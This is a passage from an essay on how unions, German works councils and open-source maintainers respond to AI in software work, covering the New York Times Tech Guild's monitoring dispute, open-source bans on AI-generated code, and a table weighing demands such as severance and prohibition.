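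Engineers at the New York Times have their own union, the Times Tech Guild, with over 700 members. The guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together* dates the first conversation about a union to 2018 and the first contract to December 2024. About six weeks before the contract, the guild went on strike in the week of the US presidential election, when the paper's website mattered most. The contract includes protections on layoffs and generative AI.

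In May 2026 the union accused the Times of breaking that contract by using AI to monitor engineers' performance without telling the union. NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026) adds that the company had refused three requests for information about its use of AI. One of the engineers, Benjamin Harnett, compared the monitoring to giving journalists an arbitrary story quota. The comparison is fair if the software counts output, because the programmers in METR's study wrote more code with AI but took longer to finish their tasks. The dispute tests whether an AI clause can help engineers who still have their jobs but are monitored more closely.

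The University of California is easier to organise because many of its technical staff already had a union. In May 2026 another 2,100 IT employees voted to join it. Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) says layoff protections in the union's last contract helped attract members. Max Belasco, who helped lead the campaign, had once accepted a promotion that moved him out of the union, and regretted it when colleagues who stayed caught up with his pay. Employers could also move people who direct coding agents out of the union by giving them a new job title.

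### Works councils in Germany

American workers mostly have to negotiate a say over AI into their contracts, while German law gives one to any workforce that elects a works council. These councils represent employees inside a company and are legally separate from unions. A workplace needs only five employees to elect one. Under the Works Constitution Act, which parliament updated for AI in 2021, an employer must tell the council about planned uses of AI early enough for it to influence them. The employer must also pay for an expert to help the council assess the technology.

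A German works council's strongest right concerns technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer needs the council's agreement to use it, and if they can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The New York Times engineers would probably have had a much easier case there.

In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council couldn't block an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A case about a coding agent on a company account might be decided differently, since the company could use the agent's logs to compare engineers.

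Councils have less power over job losses. When a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change, such as a fundamentally new way of working, it must negotiate with the council over the change and compensation. The conciliation committee can impose a compensation plan but can't forbid the change. The 34 support staff at a German retailer with a works council could probably get severance, but couldn't stop the retailer from introducing the support system.

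Many Germans don't have these rights in practice. Fewer than a tenth of eligible workplaces have a council, though those workplaces tend to be large and employ roughly two in five private-sector workers. Software engineers haven't always wanted one. When a few employees at SAP, Germany's largest software company, tried to set up a council in 2006, 91% of the staff at a meeting voted against it. The company got one anyway after the organisers went to court.

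Germany's experience with industrial robots suggests that this kind of system benefits existing workers more than young people looking for work. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner found in 2021 that robots didn't make existing manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs. Many moved to different work for the same employer. But robots reduced manufacturing employment because factories hired fewer young people. The study doesn't show how much of this was due to works councils, but the pattern is the same in American programming.

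### Why so few American engineers have unions

Only a few percent of American computer workers belong to a union. Until recently, most had little reason to join, because pay was high and often included company shares, and an engineer who disliked an employer could find another within weeks. People who expect to become managers or start companies may also not think of themselves as workers with interests opposed to management's.

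American engineers also face legal obstacles to organizing. Unions generally have to win recognition one employer at a time, then negotiate a first contract. The Times engineers got theirs more than three years after publicly announcing their union. Engineers on work visas may be especially reluctant to anger their employer, because losing the job can mean leaving the country.

KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and immigration enforcement are giving Silicon Valley staff new reasons to organise. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google and an organiser with the Tech Workers Coalition, became active over the use of Google's technology in Gaza, not over his job. The interview in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) also presents a movement that grew out of political campaigns. Such campaigns teach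 people how to organise. But colleagues who disagree about foreign policy may still agree about severance, so a union that wants a majority has reason to keep the two issues separate.

AI makes it harder for engineers to find another job, so they are more willing to organise to improve the one they have. In the games industry, where layoffs have been severe, 82% of American workers supported unionising in a survey cited by Jacobin.

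Coding agents probably make strikes by software engineers harder to win. A strike hurts an employer only if the work stops, and a few managers with coding agents may be able to keep a product running longer than they could have in 2024. For now, employers still need engineers who can review AI-written code and who understand how their systems fit together. A strike by those engineers would be expensive, but they have the least to fear from displacement, and their power may well peak before most of them feel any need to use it.

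### Unions that support the AI industry

Other unions aren't necessarily allies of software engineers who resist AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, notes that electricians, plumbers and carpenters build data centres. Without data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June 2026 would have been down nearly 8% on a year earlier. One electricians' local in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of the boom. Construction unions have fought proposals to pause data-centre building, and in March 2026 their national federation announced a training partnership with OpenAI.

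The American Federation of Teachers has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Many union members' savings also depend partly on AI companies' success, because those companies now make up so much of the stock market.

The electricians are being reasonable. A data centre gives them years of good work, and an electrician who turned it down to protect programmers would be making a large sacrifice for people who usually earn more. The president of the office workers' union OPEIU has argued that unions should oppose data centres because of what AI does to other workers. Programmers who want the electricians' support would have to offer something in return, such as backing their demands. They could first seek support from office workers, whose jobs are at risk from the same software.

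### Open-source projects that refuse AI code

Volunteers who run open-source software projects can decide what code to accept, though they can't bargain with an employer. Their rules about this get attention as resistance to AI, but most of the rules have little to do with employment.

Workload is one common reason. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski and Santos, 2026) draws on a panel of experts, who described maintainers, the people who review and accept changes, receiving large numbers of AI-assisted contributions that looked plausible but still took a person's time to check. A contributor can generate such a change with almost no effort, while the maintainer may spend an evening finding out that it doesn't work. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after people sent them too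 many worthless AI-written ones.

Other projects worry more about copyright. NetBSD, an operating system, announced in May 2024 that it would presume AI-generated code to be "tainted" and would not accept it without written approval from its core team. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, banned AI-generated code in June 2025 because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and nobody could be sure of that for a language model's output. People could still use AI for research and debugging. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics.

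All three left room for change. Gentoo's council said it could reconsider if someone made the case for a tool without these problems, and QEMU expected to revise its policy as the law became clearer. A ban based on copyright or quality should end if courts settle the legal question or the code gets good enough, while one meant to protect jobs would have to become stricter as the code improved.

Fedora, another version of Linux, chose a milder rule in October 2025. Contributors may use AI if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result. This helps with accountability, but maintainers still have to read every contribution.

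Contributors to the Rust programming language have had a harder time agreeing on a position. Early in 2026 Niko Matsakis, one of the project's long-standing leaders, published a summary of their views, which he made clear was not official policy. Some found AI useful in their own work, others objected to it on ethical grounds, and people with quite different views of AI worried about overloading reviewers. Banning AI is difficult because companies pay some of the contributors, and a company that expects its engineers to use AI may not want them to work without it.

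In November 2026 Skarman pushed through a rule against using language models on Surfer, a small project that develops a program for inspecting the signals in chip designs. The colleague who had maintained it with him for years objected, and Skarman expects the dispute to end in a fork, in which one side copies the code and continues separately. He had tried to find a compromise, but felt he had to choose between harming their relationship and letting Surfer become a project he wouldn't use or contribute to.

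Forking a project is an unusually easy way for two maintainers to settle an argument about AI. Both can keep the code and work as they like, although each loses the other's help. Engineers who dislike their employer's AI policy have no equivalent option because they can't copy the company.

Skarman also fears that programmers will have to pay a large American company to be able to do their work. That would matter to people who learned to program with only a computer and free software. He thinks it is too late for bans to keep AI code out of the largest projects. Still, the latest release of Spade, which has the same rule, had a record 14 contributors.

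Bans like these protect few jobs, because a company can use Gentoo for free and still write its own products with coding agents. They may help people trying to enter the profession, since a graduate who can't get a junior job can still learn by writing code that an experienced person reviews. That benefit depends on maintainers having time to teach, which is one more reason to keep low-effort AI contributions out.

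### What each demand costs, and who pays

Economists' main complaint about protected occupations is that the protection benefits insiders but harms customers and would-be entrants. This complaint applies much more to some demands in recent contracts than to others.

| Demand | Example | Who bears the cost | Effect on people outside the job | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Writers can't be made to use AI | Studios, if the work takes longer | Protects new hires too, but adds no jobs | In force since 2023 |
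| Notice and bargaining | Politico's 60 days | The employer, and customers who wait for a useful tool | Very little | An arbitrator enforced it |
| Retraining | AI courses for American teachers | AI companies and the union | Could help outsiders if courses are open to them | Under way, with no evidence that it saves jobs |
| Severance | Up to 39 weeks' pay at Blizzard | Owners, or customers if prices rise | Doesn't keep anyone out | Signed in September 2026 |
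| A share of the gains | Writers can raise payment when studios license scripts for AI training | Owners and AI companies | None, unless the money goes beyond members | Worked on the docks, only on paper for AI |
| Prohibition | No AI layoffs at *TIME*, no AI code in Surfer | Owners and customers, or volunteers who do more by hand | Can hurt applicants if the employer cuts hiring instead | Projects enforce code bans, layoff bans remain largely untested |

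Among the demands that cost an employer real money, severance is the best answer to the charge, because it lets customers have the cheaper product and doesn't stop anyone else from being hired. Suppose the retailer's 34 support staff each earn $3,000 a month and have five years' service. Blizzard's terms would give them about $9,700 each, or $330,000 in total. The retailer would recover that from its savings on wages in a little over three months, ignoring what the new system costs to run. If the savings from automation wouldn't cover the severance, they are probably too small to justify cutting 34 jobs.

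Some of Blizzard's other terms do favour insiders. Laid-off members have a right of recall, which can put them ahead of a graduate who applies for the same job. Before Blizzard lays off a member, it must let go any contractor it hired in the past year for similar work. This stops the company from replacing staff with cheaper labour, but the contractor may need the income just as much. ZeniMax workers handled the same problem more generously when 77 contractors joined their union and got better pay and job security.

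Retraining programmers to direct coding agents is useful if employers want more people to do that work, but much less useful if one person can direct the agents that replaced five. Training for a different occupation could help more, but it takes longer, and an employer gains little by paying for it.

None of these AI clauses requires an employer to keep hiring juniors, although young programmers have lost the most so far. The closest thing is a staffing rule elsewhere in the writers' contract, which requires studios to employ at least two writers, besides the one in charge, while certain series are in production. The 2026 version extends this to more programmes. Such a rule protects a number of jobs rather than the people who hold them, so a newcomer can benefit as much as a veteran. But like the dockworkers' rules on gang size, it can keep people employed when there is no work for them.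 A software union that asked for a minimum number of junior engineers would need to show that the juniors were learning something the company would later need.
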